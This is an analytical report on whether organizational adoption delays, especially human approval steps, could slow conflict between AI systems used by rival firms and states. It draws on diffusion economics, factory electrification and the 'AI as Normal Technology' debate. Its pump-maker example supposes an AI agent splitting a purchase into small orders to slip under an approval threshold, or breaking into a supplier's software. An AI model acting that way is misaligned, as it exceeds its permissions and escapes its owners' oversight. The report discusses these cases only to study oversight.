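# Organizational adoption delays as a brake on conflict between AI systems in firms and states

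## What would it mean for organizations to slow a conflict between AI systems?

An organizational adoption delay is the time between a technology becoming available and a firm, ministry or armed force using it routinely. Economists and historians have long studied such delays, mostly to explain why new machines took decades to raise output. The delays also matter to people who study the risks of AI, because firms and governments are giving AI systems the means to trade, place orders, change software and advise commanders in battle. Systems that work for rivals may harm one another's owners, and they can act faster than anyone can follow. Delays inside the organizations that own them might slow such a conflict to a pace that people can follow.

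The strongest form of the claim is that an AI system inside a firm or ministry can compete only as fast as that organization can buy it, authorize it, connect it to real accounts and machines, and act on its output. Even if the system could work out how to hurt a rival in four seconds, the organization would still have to sign a contract, complete a security review, give the system a login and approve the action before any harm occurred. The rival would have to complete the same steps before it could respond.

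Slow organizations could slow a conflict between AI systems because a chain of work moves only as fast as its slowest stage. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this point to research at AI companies in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar argument about hacking between states. Decisions about whether and how to use offensive cyber capabilities can be slow, and people will probably want or need to stay involved in them, so human bottlenecks may remain after AI has removed the others. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the much broader claim that AI changes the world when organizations adopt it, not when laboratories invent it.

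### The terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an *AI agent* as a system that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its surroundings, all "with little to no human oversight". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop. A language model plans a step, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the plan into an action such as a database query or an e-mail. The result goes back to the model, and the loop starts again. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person allows the next action. The pause for a human signature can therefore be a software setting, which people can remove.

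An *embedded AI system* acts only through an organization's accounts, staff, budget and legal authority. As long as it keeps to its permissions, it can spend only its owner's money and access only the machines its owner has given it passwords for. Much of the writing on AI takeover is about a different kind of system. In *the polarity problem draft*, for instance, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model AIs that already pursue their own goals autonomously.

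Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome *unipolar* if a single superintelligent AI shapes the future, and *multipolar* if several do, by cooperating or fighting. The terms can also apply to the owners of AI systems, so a world is multipolar when several systems or owners hold comparable power. The unipolar extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his definition of it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Organizational delay can slow a conflict only while rivals still exist.

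A *misaligned* AI pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that frontier AI companies have yet to find a clear method for preventing this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that even aligned agents can fight if the people behind them have diverging interests. An aggressive firm's system is dangerous to rivals because it does what the firm wants. Requiring a manager's approval slows an attack in both cases, because reading the proposal takes time. The manager may also refuse an attack that a misaligned system proposes, but will approve one they asked for.

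*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats *delegation* as the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which is about supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum between people and machines, on which each firm has to decide where human approval begins. A *standing delegation* is permission given in advance for a whole class of actions, so that no person approves each one.

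*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population of users, including the changes they make to use it well. *Adoption lag* is the delay described at the start, as measured for one organization. A *capability overhang* is the gap between what available AI systems can do and what organizations currently let them do.

Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* for any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, where at least one party could be made better off without making another worse off. Two fishing firms that empty a shared lake are in conflict by this definition, though neither attacked the other. The definition needed here is narrower because it requires a deliberate move against a rival, but wider because it includes attacks that greatly benefit the attacker. It excludes selling a better product for less, but covers commercial attacks (such as cutting off a competitor's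 supplies), sabotage of plant or data, cyber operations, and coercion between states, from trade threats up to force.

### One attack, gate by gate

Suppose that two firms, Harrow and Teller, make industrial pumps, and that both buy their housings from the same small foundry. Harrow's AI system works out that the foundry cannot serve two large customers at once. If Harrow buys up next year's whole output, Teller will have nothing to put its pumps in. Before Teller loses a single housing, quite a few people have to do something:

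1. **Buying.** Harrow's head of procurement finds the budget for an AI system in the first place. The security team vets the vendor and lawyers settle who pays for mistaken orders.
2. **Connecting.** IT staff give the system its powers. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a typical set for a procurement agent: it can search approved catalogues, retrieve contract data, compare quotes, draft purchase orders, and write to human approvers and outside vendors. Its credentials open nothing else.
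3. **Trial.** The system runs in what *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode. It handles real or realistic cases alongside the existing process, with no outside effect of its own, while staff look for missing data, invented answers and fragile connections.
4. **Checking.** Now live, the system spots the foundry's limit and drafts the order within seconds, with an exclusivity clause. The sum exceeds the threshold for human approval, so the software holds it. A buyer checks the quantities, the finance department checks the cash, and a lawyer reads the clause against competition law.
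5. **Signing.** Firms commonly separate duties, as Reid and colleagues note, so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. The buyer who put the order forward needs a director's signature, and for a sum this large the director may want the board.
6. **The foundry's consent.** The owner has a lawyer too, and may well telephone Teller first.

Teller then has to notice, and its own system's best reply (a lawsuit, a second foundry, a counter-offer) passes through Teller's own list.

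If anything, this case overstates how much freedom companies give AI agents. Reid and colleagues spoke with insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and agent suppliers, and found in mid-2026 that companies were mostly using agents in two ways. Some agents worked internally, on output that staff or software could check. Others dealt with the public, under strict guardrails and with narrow jobs such as answering customer queries. An agent with broad discretion to negotiate with a supplier would have been unusual.

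But small changes to the case remove gates. If Harrow has given a standing delegation for all orders below the threshold, the system could split the purchase into two hundred small orders, and nobody would sign any of them. If the system broke into the foundry's scheduling software and deleted Teller's orders, it would need neither the foundry's consent nor the lawyer. Conflicts between states have more gates. If a trade ministry's AI system recommends withholding export licences for pump housings, the ministry needs officials, government lawyers, a minister and possibly a cabinet to act before anything stops at the border.

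### Four delays

Harrow's list mixes delays that behave very differently during a conflict. *Entry lag* is the time Harrow needs to buy, authorize, connect and trial the system for the first time. *The Integrator Advantage* proposes ninety days for a company's first controlled agent. This is a recommendation for one well-chosen process, not a measurement, and large firms with older software may need far longer. The date of purchase is a poor guide to deployment, since firms can own a tool long before it changes how they work. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines firms' use of ChatGPT, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

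*Update lag* is the time Harrow needs to replace the system with a newer version. Contracts and logins carry over, but testing should start again, because the old version's record of keeping to its limits is weak evidence about the new one. Firms may not actually retest. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers now build agents into everyday office software, so users get them by default, and an update that arrives the same way may not be checked at all. Entry lag and update lag together make up adoption lag.

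*Approval lag* is the time a proposed action waits for a person to allow it. It results from what *READY or Not* (2026) calls an oversight policy, the rules for when an agent may act alone and when a person may step in, either during the work or after a finished result. The wait can be most of the elapsed time. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. The wait is presumably no shorter when the person approving the action is a pump buyer rather than an AI engineer.

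*Exit lag* is the time Harrow needs to remove or replace the system once the firm depends on it. Suppose a regulator objects to the exclusivity clause and the board wants the system off. By then, the two buyers who knew the foundry have left, and the supplier records exist only in a form that the system maintains. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) asks designers to decide before deployment what a system may do, under what authority and oversight, and how people can take back control. A firm that skipped the last item learns how long its exit lag is only when it urgently needs to remove the system.

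Harrow faces entry lag once per system, update lag once per version, and exit lag once, when it wants to get out. It faces approval lag at every move that no standing delegation covers. This difference in frequency matters more than the length of any one delay. A long entry lag postpones the first attack, perhaps by years, but doesn't slow the second. Once Harrow and Teller both have working systems, human approval is the only part of the adoption process that affects the pace of the conflict between them. Other delays remain, such as waiting for the foundry's lawyer or for a housing to be cast, which takes weeks, but these come from the particular attack rather than the use of AI, and a cyber operation may involve neither.

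### Why the pace matters

Time gives people a chance to notice harm and reverse it, but whether a slower conflict leaves more room to recover needs its own evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents running at machine speed can spread through a system before a human can intervene, and that oversight which relies on escalation at human pace becomes overloaded. In the pump case, people have several chances to intervene. The lawyer can strike out the clause, the director can refuse, and after the signature Teller still has the housings in its warehouse and can go to court. Deleting Teller's orders from the foundry's computers would leave far fewer chances to intervene.

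Approval gates are most useful before actions that cannot be undone. Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an e-mail, executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an e-mail. A firm that reviews every draft but automates the sending delays the reversible step instead of the irreversible one.

Between states, the concern is escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it likely that, beyond the near term, AI systems will cause conflicts to escalate faster than diplomats can respond. It leaves open how much this raises the risk of war between great powers, partly because AI might also improve early warning and crisis management.

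The pace of conflict also affects whether a multipolar world is desirable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a one in ten chance of sharing human values. A single winner then gives humanity a 10% chance, whereas a large population would contain some friendly members, and humans might keep influence as part of a coalition. They therefore tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome. Their main reservation is that persistent conflict could make humanity a "civilian casualty". This reservation would weaken if organizations reliably slowed such conflicts and left time to settle them.

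### Three claims to test

The idea that organizations slow conflict between AI systems bundles together three claims, and each could fail while the others hold:

- The lags are long, compared with the time an attack needs to do its damage.
- The lags bind every side.
- The lags persist as organizations delegate more.

The easiest evidence to find on the length of organizational delays covers the period before an AI system is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time for coding assistants to spread among software developers at one to four years from release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. These figures don't measure how long a hospital's system, once installed, waits for a doctor's approval.

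Why the lags have to bind every side becomes clear from a small model in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft. Write AT for the time the first AI needs to plan and execute a decisive attack, DT for the time the second needs to mount a defence, and LT for how far the second lags behind the first. The attacker wins when

AT < LT + DT.

Both AIs also need time before they can attack or defend at all. The model assumes that this time is the same for both, so it cancels out of the inequality. Equal organizational delays would cancel too. If approvals add a month to both Harrow's attack and Teller's defence, the outcome is the same, a month later. If only Teller's approvals add a month, its caution makes it an easier target. The model applies only loosely here, since it concerns autonomous AIs and attacks that permanently disempower the victim, but the arithmetic does not depend on those features.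 Unequal delay is also plausible. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can approve their own use of highly autonomous agents, without the risk and compliance departments that slow institutions down.

Persistence looks like the hardest of the three to establish, because the delays give organizations a reason to remove them. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act autonomously to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. Pistillo and colleagues describe this pressure inside AI companies, where once machines do most of the work, each remaining human step holds up everything else and the disadvantage of keeping it grows. The companies have already handed over most of the execution and much of the review, while people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. If Harrow followed a similar order, the director's signature would be the last step to go. Some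 signatures may be backed by law rather than only by a firm's habits. Hammond and colleagues cite American legislation that would require human oversight of nuclear strategy decisions. Harrow's approval threshold, by contrast, is a number in a settings file, and Harrow can raise it whenever Teller seems to be getting ahead.

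## Why do new technologies take so long to change organizations?

Harrow could raise its approval threshold in an afternoon, but most research on technological delay is about slower changes, such as rebuilding a purchasing department around a new machine. Economists who study these changes usually start by graphing the share of firms, farms or households using a technology over time. The line tends to look like a stretched S, nearly flat for some years, then steep, then flat again as the last holdouts adopt the technology. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the method to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest.

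### Contagion and thresholds

One explanation of the S is that organizations copy each other. In 1969 Frank Bass turned this idea into what *Network-Based Marketing* calls the most influential diffusion model. In its usual form the equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, 1 − F is the share who have not, and dF/dt is the rate at which F grows. The constant p is the rate at which organizations adopt independently of others, and q is the strength of imitation. We multiply q by F because organizations have more users to copy as the technology spreads. When q is larger than p, adoption follows an S-curve.

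If p is zero, so that imitation does all the work, the solution is the logistic curve that Griliches used:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + qt)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and a only shifts the curve in time. Adoption grows fastest when half of the eventual adopters have joined. The logistic curve can't explain the first adopter, who has nobody to copy.

The rival explanation is that firms differ in size, skills and equipment, and each adopts once its own benefit exceeds its own cost, without needing to copy others. Fink and colleagues call these rank or probit models. If the cost falls steadily and most firms' benefits lie near the average, a few firms adopt early, most adopt close together and a few adopt late, which also produces an S-curve.

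The two accounts lead to different predictions when a technology becomes cheap and easy to try. Suppose the price of an AI purchasing system drops to almost nothing and any firm can test it over a weekend. In the threshold account, every firm held back only by the price adopts at once. The remaining firms face other costs, such as retraining buyers or rewriting contracts, so further discounts will have little effect on them.

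In the contagion account, making trials free shortens the delay only modestly. Suppose p, the rate at which firms adopt without copying others, is 0.01 per year, and q, the rate at which they copy each other, is 0.4. With these made-up but reasonable values, adoption is fastest after nine years. If free trials double p, the peak comes after about seven years. Halving the original wait requires doubling q as well. How readily firms copy each other depends on how much they can see of one another's results, and a firm that has used AI to corner a supplier will probably not publicize it. The supplier will have noticed, however, and that may be enough to persuade it to buy its own system.

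Mark Granovetter's model of collective behaviour combines the two ideas. Each actor has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before it does. Suppose that the first of ten pump makers adopts a system unprompted, the second adopts once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on until all ten have it. If the second firm were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, adoption would stop at one firm. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of such models, stresses this sensitivity, and also that adoption in an industry can stay low and appear stable until a critical mass sets off a rapid cascade. Low adoption this year is therefore only weak evidence that adoption will be low next year.

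Adoption curves rarely show which account is right. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) applied a set of statistical tests to the dates on which households installed solar panels. The key quantity fluctuated and repeatedly changed sign. This counted against Granovetter-style social thresholds as the main driver, but the test could not distinguish between several versions of contagion. Firms' AI purchases are harder to date than solar installations, so they are unlikely to give a clearer answer.

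### Electric motors and the factories built for steam

The economic historian Paul David made the electrification of American factories the standard example of a technology that arrived long before its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same history to AI. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machines in American manufacturing. Their share reached 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (1919 and 1929 figures from David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

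The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain why this took more than four decades. One engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

The first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. From the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a much shorter shaft. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes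 overhead. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the structure no longer had to carry the shafting.

Most of the gain came from this rearrangement. Devine puts fuel at about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so even a large saving on coal hardly mattered. Manufacturers who switched to unit drive often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. But these reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they may not be representative.

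David and Wright argue that owners delayed rebuilding mainly because their old factories still worked. Scrapping a serviceable steam-age plant was unprofitable, so owners waited until they needed a new one, and many built one during the investment boom of the 1920s. Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute only part of this acceleration to reorganization. Power from the utilities had also become much cheaper from the mid-1910s, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour.

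*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina to give a closer view than national totals can of what electricity did for the firms that adopted it first. The share of the state's textile producers using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Damron followed the same mills over time and found that those that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to those that did not. Fully electrified mills were also well ahead of mills that kept some steam or water power, as David's account would predict.

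A 10% advantage lets a mill undersell its neighbour, but not ruin it quickly. Damron also found that factories in other industries were more likely to electrify if they stood within 30 km of a hydropower plant, or if a corporation owned them, probably because corporations could raise more capital. An AI system doesn't need a new power line, because it arrives over a network that the firm already pays for. But job descriptions, incompatible databases and approval chains that managers designed for people are still the equivalent of the shafts.

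Rebuilding these things costs money before it yields anything, and the cost can hide the progress. Suppose Harrow takes ten of its hundred purchasing clerks off their normal work for a year to clean up supplier records and write new procedures. Harrow pays the same wages and processes fewer orders, so its measured productivity falls. The improved records and procedures are an asset, but statisticians don't count them. When the clerks return and the new procedures start to work, output rises by more than the measured inputs can explain.

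Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model this pattern for whole economies. Official figures first understate productivity growth and later overstate it, so the error traces a dip followed by a rise, like the letter J. After adjusting for the uncounted investments that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. In an earlier working-paper version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), they estimated that the effect of AI was small but growing, though this is weak evidence about the much more capable systems that came later. Disappointing productivity figures are therefore compatible with rapid preparation, and a rival could misread them. Teller, for example, could look at Harrow's bad year and conclude that the AI project had failed.

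### What the long averages measure

Electricity in one country is a single case, but studies of many technologies and countries also find long delays. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimates an average of 45 years from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extends the work to 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, in 139 countries, and finds an average of 42 years.

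Nobody recorded when each country first bought a technology, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the dates from the shape of each country's curve. If two countries' curves have the same shape but one runs twenty years later, that country's adoption lag is twenty years longer. If one curve levels off lower, that country has a lower *intensity of use*, meaning it uses the technology less once it has it. Comin and Mestieri left out about a third of their estimates, which were too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before its invention.

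The lags have shrunk a great deal. Spindles took 130 years on average, cars 36, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. Across the whole set, the lag is about 1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, or roughly two-thirds shorter over a century. Fink and colleagues later added newer technologies and found lags of 7 years for third-generation mobile networks and 2 for the fourth generation. But those two figures count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

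Countries outside the West used the average technology about half as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for newer inventions, even though these arrived sooner. A ministry with one computer in the minister's outer office counts as having adopted computing, as does a ministry that runs its payroll, archives and border posts on computers. An organization can go on handing more work to a technology for decades after adopting it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread along a logistic S-curve once one measures how much each adopter uses them.

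Slow organizations probably account for a good deal less than all of the 42 years, because the lag is measured from invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and report an average lag of 37 years, but for much of that time there was hardly an electric car worth buying. They date solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, which gives a lag of 56 years. Adoption lag, as defined earlier, runs from a usable product to routine use. By that definition, the periods behind the historical averages start too early and also end too early, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel.

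The average lag is also a poor forecast for any particular technology. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies, taken alone, account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28%. The type of technology is therefore a better predictor of the lag than the country adopting it, and an average across steamships, fertilizer and kidney transplants is a poor guide to the lag for AI.

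### States and armed forces

Armed forces have a stronger motive than cotton mills to copy a useful innovation, since falling behind may mean defeat, but they still copy unevenly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tries to explain why with his "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He told CNAS (2010), an American defence think tank, that the theory describes how financial and organizational constraints limit what states can do.

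When a military innovation is mainly expensive, rich states buy it and poorer ones look for a substitute, such as an alliance with a state that has it. Fewer states succeed in adopting an innovation that mainly requires an armed force to change how it recruits, trains and fights, because money is not enough. An established force may have the most trouble, because it has more officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting.

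Horowitz's example of the second problem is the Soviet navy during the Cold War. According to a review of the book in the military magazine Al Jundi, the Soviet Union had the money and had naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built an aircraft carrier comparable to the American ones. Part of the reason was organizational, since a carrier is useful only if pilots, deck crews, escort ships and supply vessels practise together for years. The case is imperfect evidence, though, because the Soviet Union was a land power with fewer oceans to fight across and may simply have wanted carriers less.

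The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because one has to know in advance which organizations are flexible. In studying which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, Horowitz used a group's age as the indicator, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, argue that size is a better indicator. Scholars cannot agree on how to rank a few dozen armed groups even in hindsight, so an intelligence agency will struggle to predict which foreign ministry will reorganize quickly around AI.

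Horowitz's two scales are financial cost and organizational change. Software that a state can rent is much cheaper than an aircraft carrier, but the organizational change it demands may vary enormously with the use. This suggests that many states will have AI systems and far fewer will use them well. An office that already works on computers, such as a signals intelligence unit, probably has less to change than an armoured division.

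Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that when a technology has many uses, as electricity and computing do, the great power that spreads it most widely through its economy pulls ahead of its rivals. This contradicts the common view that a country pulls ahead by inventing and dominating the most advanced industries. Ding holds that broad technical training does more to spread such technologies than a few brilliant laboratories do. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the new chemical science, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing further, trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan looked ready to overtake the United States because of its electronics industry, but it did not, which Ding attributes partly to the slower spread of computing through the rest of the Japanese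 economy.

If Ding is right, being first to build a powerful AI model benefits a state less than people tend to assume, so a state has less reason to panic when a rival gets there first. But the argument is about economic growth over several decades. A state could be slower than its rivals to spread AI through its hospitals and factories and still have one office capable of shutting down a neighbour's power grid within a year.

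### Early adopters and the limits of the comparison

The same objection applies to most of the evidence above, because it consists of averages across whole economies and a conflict requires only two parties with the technology. Even 2% adoption among a thousand firms means twenty firms have it, which makes 190 possible pairs of rivals.

The fastest adoptions therefore matter more than typical ones. Comin and Mestieri found an average lag of 42 years from invention, but the quickest tenth of their cases took 8 years or less. For the internet alone, the quickest tenth of countries took about 3 years. These figures are for countries, and the first firm in a country may have adopted the technology before it appeared in national statistics. If Damron's corporations are typical, the organizations with the most capital adopt first, and their conflicts would also do the most damage.

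One reply to this is that early adopters usually adopt badly. The mill at Taftville had electricity but still ran its looms from the old shafts. A firm that adds an AI system to its purchasing department without reorganizing it may only fill in forms faster. This reply seems largely right about AI as a source of general prosperity, since the big gains require changes in thousands of firms and in the links between them.

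The argument from historical delays is weaker for conflict. David's factories had to move nearly every machine before they saw the gains, whereas an attack may need only one well-organized office. Harrow could leave its foundry work, payroll and sales unchanged, rebuild a twelve-person purchasing team around the AI system, and go after Teller's housings within the year. The more of the organization an attack has to involve, the more of the historical delay remains. An export embargo involves several ministries and the customs service, but a break-in to a supplier's computers might involve six people.

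None of these studies measured anything like approval lag, because the older technologies had none. The owner of a cotton mill might wait ten years for a power line, but once the motor was running, nobody had to approve each operation. The closest historical parallel to delegation is intensity of use, the amount of work an organization hands over to a technology after adopting it. Intensity of use varied widely long after first adoption, so a firm that owns an AI system may keep most decisions with its staff for years. But delegation could increase faster than the use of electricity did, because a firm may only have to change the permissions of an AI system it has already connected, while a mill had to buy motors and move looms.

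## What does the "AI as normal technology" view claim, and who disputes it?

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as the electric motor did. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool, think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The essay is hard to test because it describes current AI, forecasts its future and gives advice. If firms hand too much power to their AI systems, for example, that is evidence against the forecast but not against the advice.

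### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first may take decades to work its way through the last. (Adoption lag spans their third stage and part of their fourth.)

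"AI as Normal Technology" uses the self-driving car as an example of a limit on innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but a car can't learn that way because its mistakes can kill people. Each version had to be safe enough to drive in slightly harder conditions, where it collected the data for the next version, and this took more than two decades. Offices have a milder form of the same problem. Much of the knowledge in an organization is unwritten, so developers may have to fit an AI system to each company separately. At Harrow, the pump maker in the earlier example, nobody has written down which suppliers will quietly accept a late change to an order.

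The limits on adoption are tightest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that were decades old, and none used modern AI methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in the tests drew on diagnoses doctors had already made.

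Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce many of these limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm for consequential tasks. But they also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Share trading is among the most consequential kinds of office work, yet firms had automated it before those curbs existed. High stakes slow adoption when the adopter expects to suffer the consequences of errors, but they may slow it much less when speed itself is profitable.

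Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the four stages that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the pace of invention matters less than people assume. Their conclusion fits embedded AI systems well, because Harrow can't attack Teller with a model it hasn't connected.

### Control without a signature on every action

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on human approval of every AI decision. They describe such a rule as an extreme form of oversight that usually gives up most of the benefit of automation. They write that either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

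Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that let an AI system run. Auditors check the system before and during use, and monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves oddly. The system gets access only to what its task requires, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. For the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to build narrow automatic tools while people keep overall control.

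None of these measures delays each individual move. The best-known argument for slow AI therefore offers little support for approval lag, the one adoption delay that recurs throughout a conflict. It mostly supports a long entry lag, followed by a gradual widening of permissions as people come to trust the system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusts it with a consequential decision.

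That filter catches systems that make mistakes, but not ones that serve an aggressive owner well. If Harrow's system corners small suppliers, Harrow will use it on larger ones.

### Races between firms and between states

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI arms race" to mean a contest in which companies, governments or armed forces deploy increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight, and the careless push out the careful. They regard this as an old problem. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because others bore the cost of accidents. These races ended once regulation made the companies pay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ by sector and want each sector's regulators to address the race in that sector.

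Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that companies can lose out by neglecting safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when the essay appeared. They believe safety helped cause these results, though four firms are a small sample. Market forces were also not the only cause, since by their own account losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

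"AI as Normal Technology" includes a counterexample to its own argument. Social media companies raced to make their feeds more compelling, and neither customers nor regulators stopped them. When a car hits a pedestrian, it is usually clear whose car it was, but researchers still argue about whether a feed has harmed a teenager, and which feed.

These cases all involve accidents, and deliberate attacks are different. A firm whose car crashes loses customers, but if Harrow cuts off Teller's supply of pump housings, Harrow's customers may notice only that Harrow always has pumps in stock. Harrow would gain business from the attack. A competition authority or a court could still punish Harrow if Teller can show who did it and how. Buying up a foundry's capacity leaves a contract with Harrow's name on it, whereas breaking into the foundry's computers is closer to the social media case.

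Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect states to race to adopt AI carelessly, because a country that regulates AI badly suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries did not race to build it as they had raced to build nuclear weapons, and local fears about safety held the industry back in many places. They accept that a government locked in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its industry win, but in early 2025 they saw a rush to build models and not a rush to adopt them haphazardly.

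This reasoning is sound for accidents but not for attacks, because a cyber operation against a rival's power grid is designed to do its damage abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim accordingly. They exclude military AI from the essay and treat cyberattacks on other countries separately, as misuse. The remedy for accidents doesn't work for attacks either, because no regulator above the American and Chinese governments can revoke a licence or hold the attacker liable. Fear of retaliation, treaties and trading partners can restrain governments to some extent, but retaliation is itself part of the conflict. Readers who take the essay as evidence that slow adoption will restrain states are applying it to cases its argument doesn't cover.

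### Where the view stood in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) later called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He had in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI.

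He doubts that even this would change the world quickly. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four dimensions of progress, none of which implies another, whereas commentators tend to treat them as one event. A company could announce that its AI had built its own successor when the system had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the good ones. A more capable system would still face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the clinical trials for a new medical treatment, which often take 10 to 15 years.

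Narayanan also thinks existing AI could transform the economy if organizations removed the barriers to using it, which he expects to take a couple of decades. He therefore rejects the idea that the first country to reach some capability milestone will collect the economic rewards. In this report's terms, he is describing a very large capability overhang. A single organization that removed its own barriers could jump ahead without waiting for a better model.

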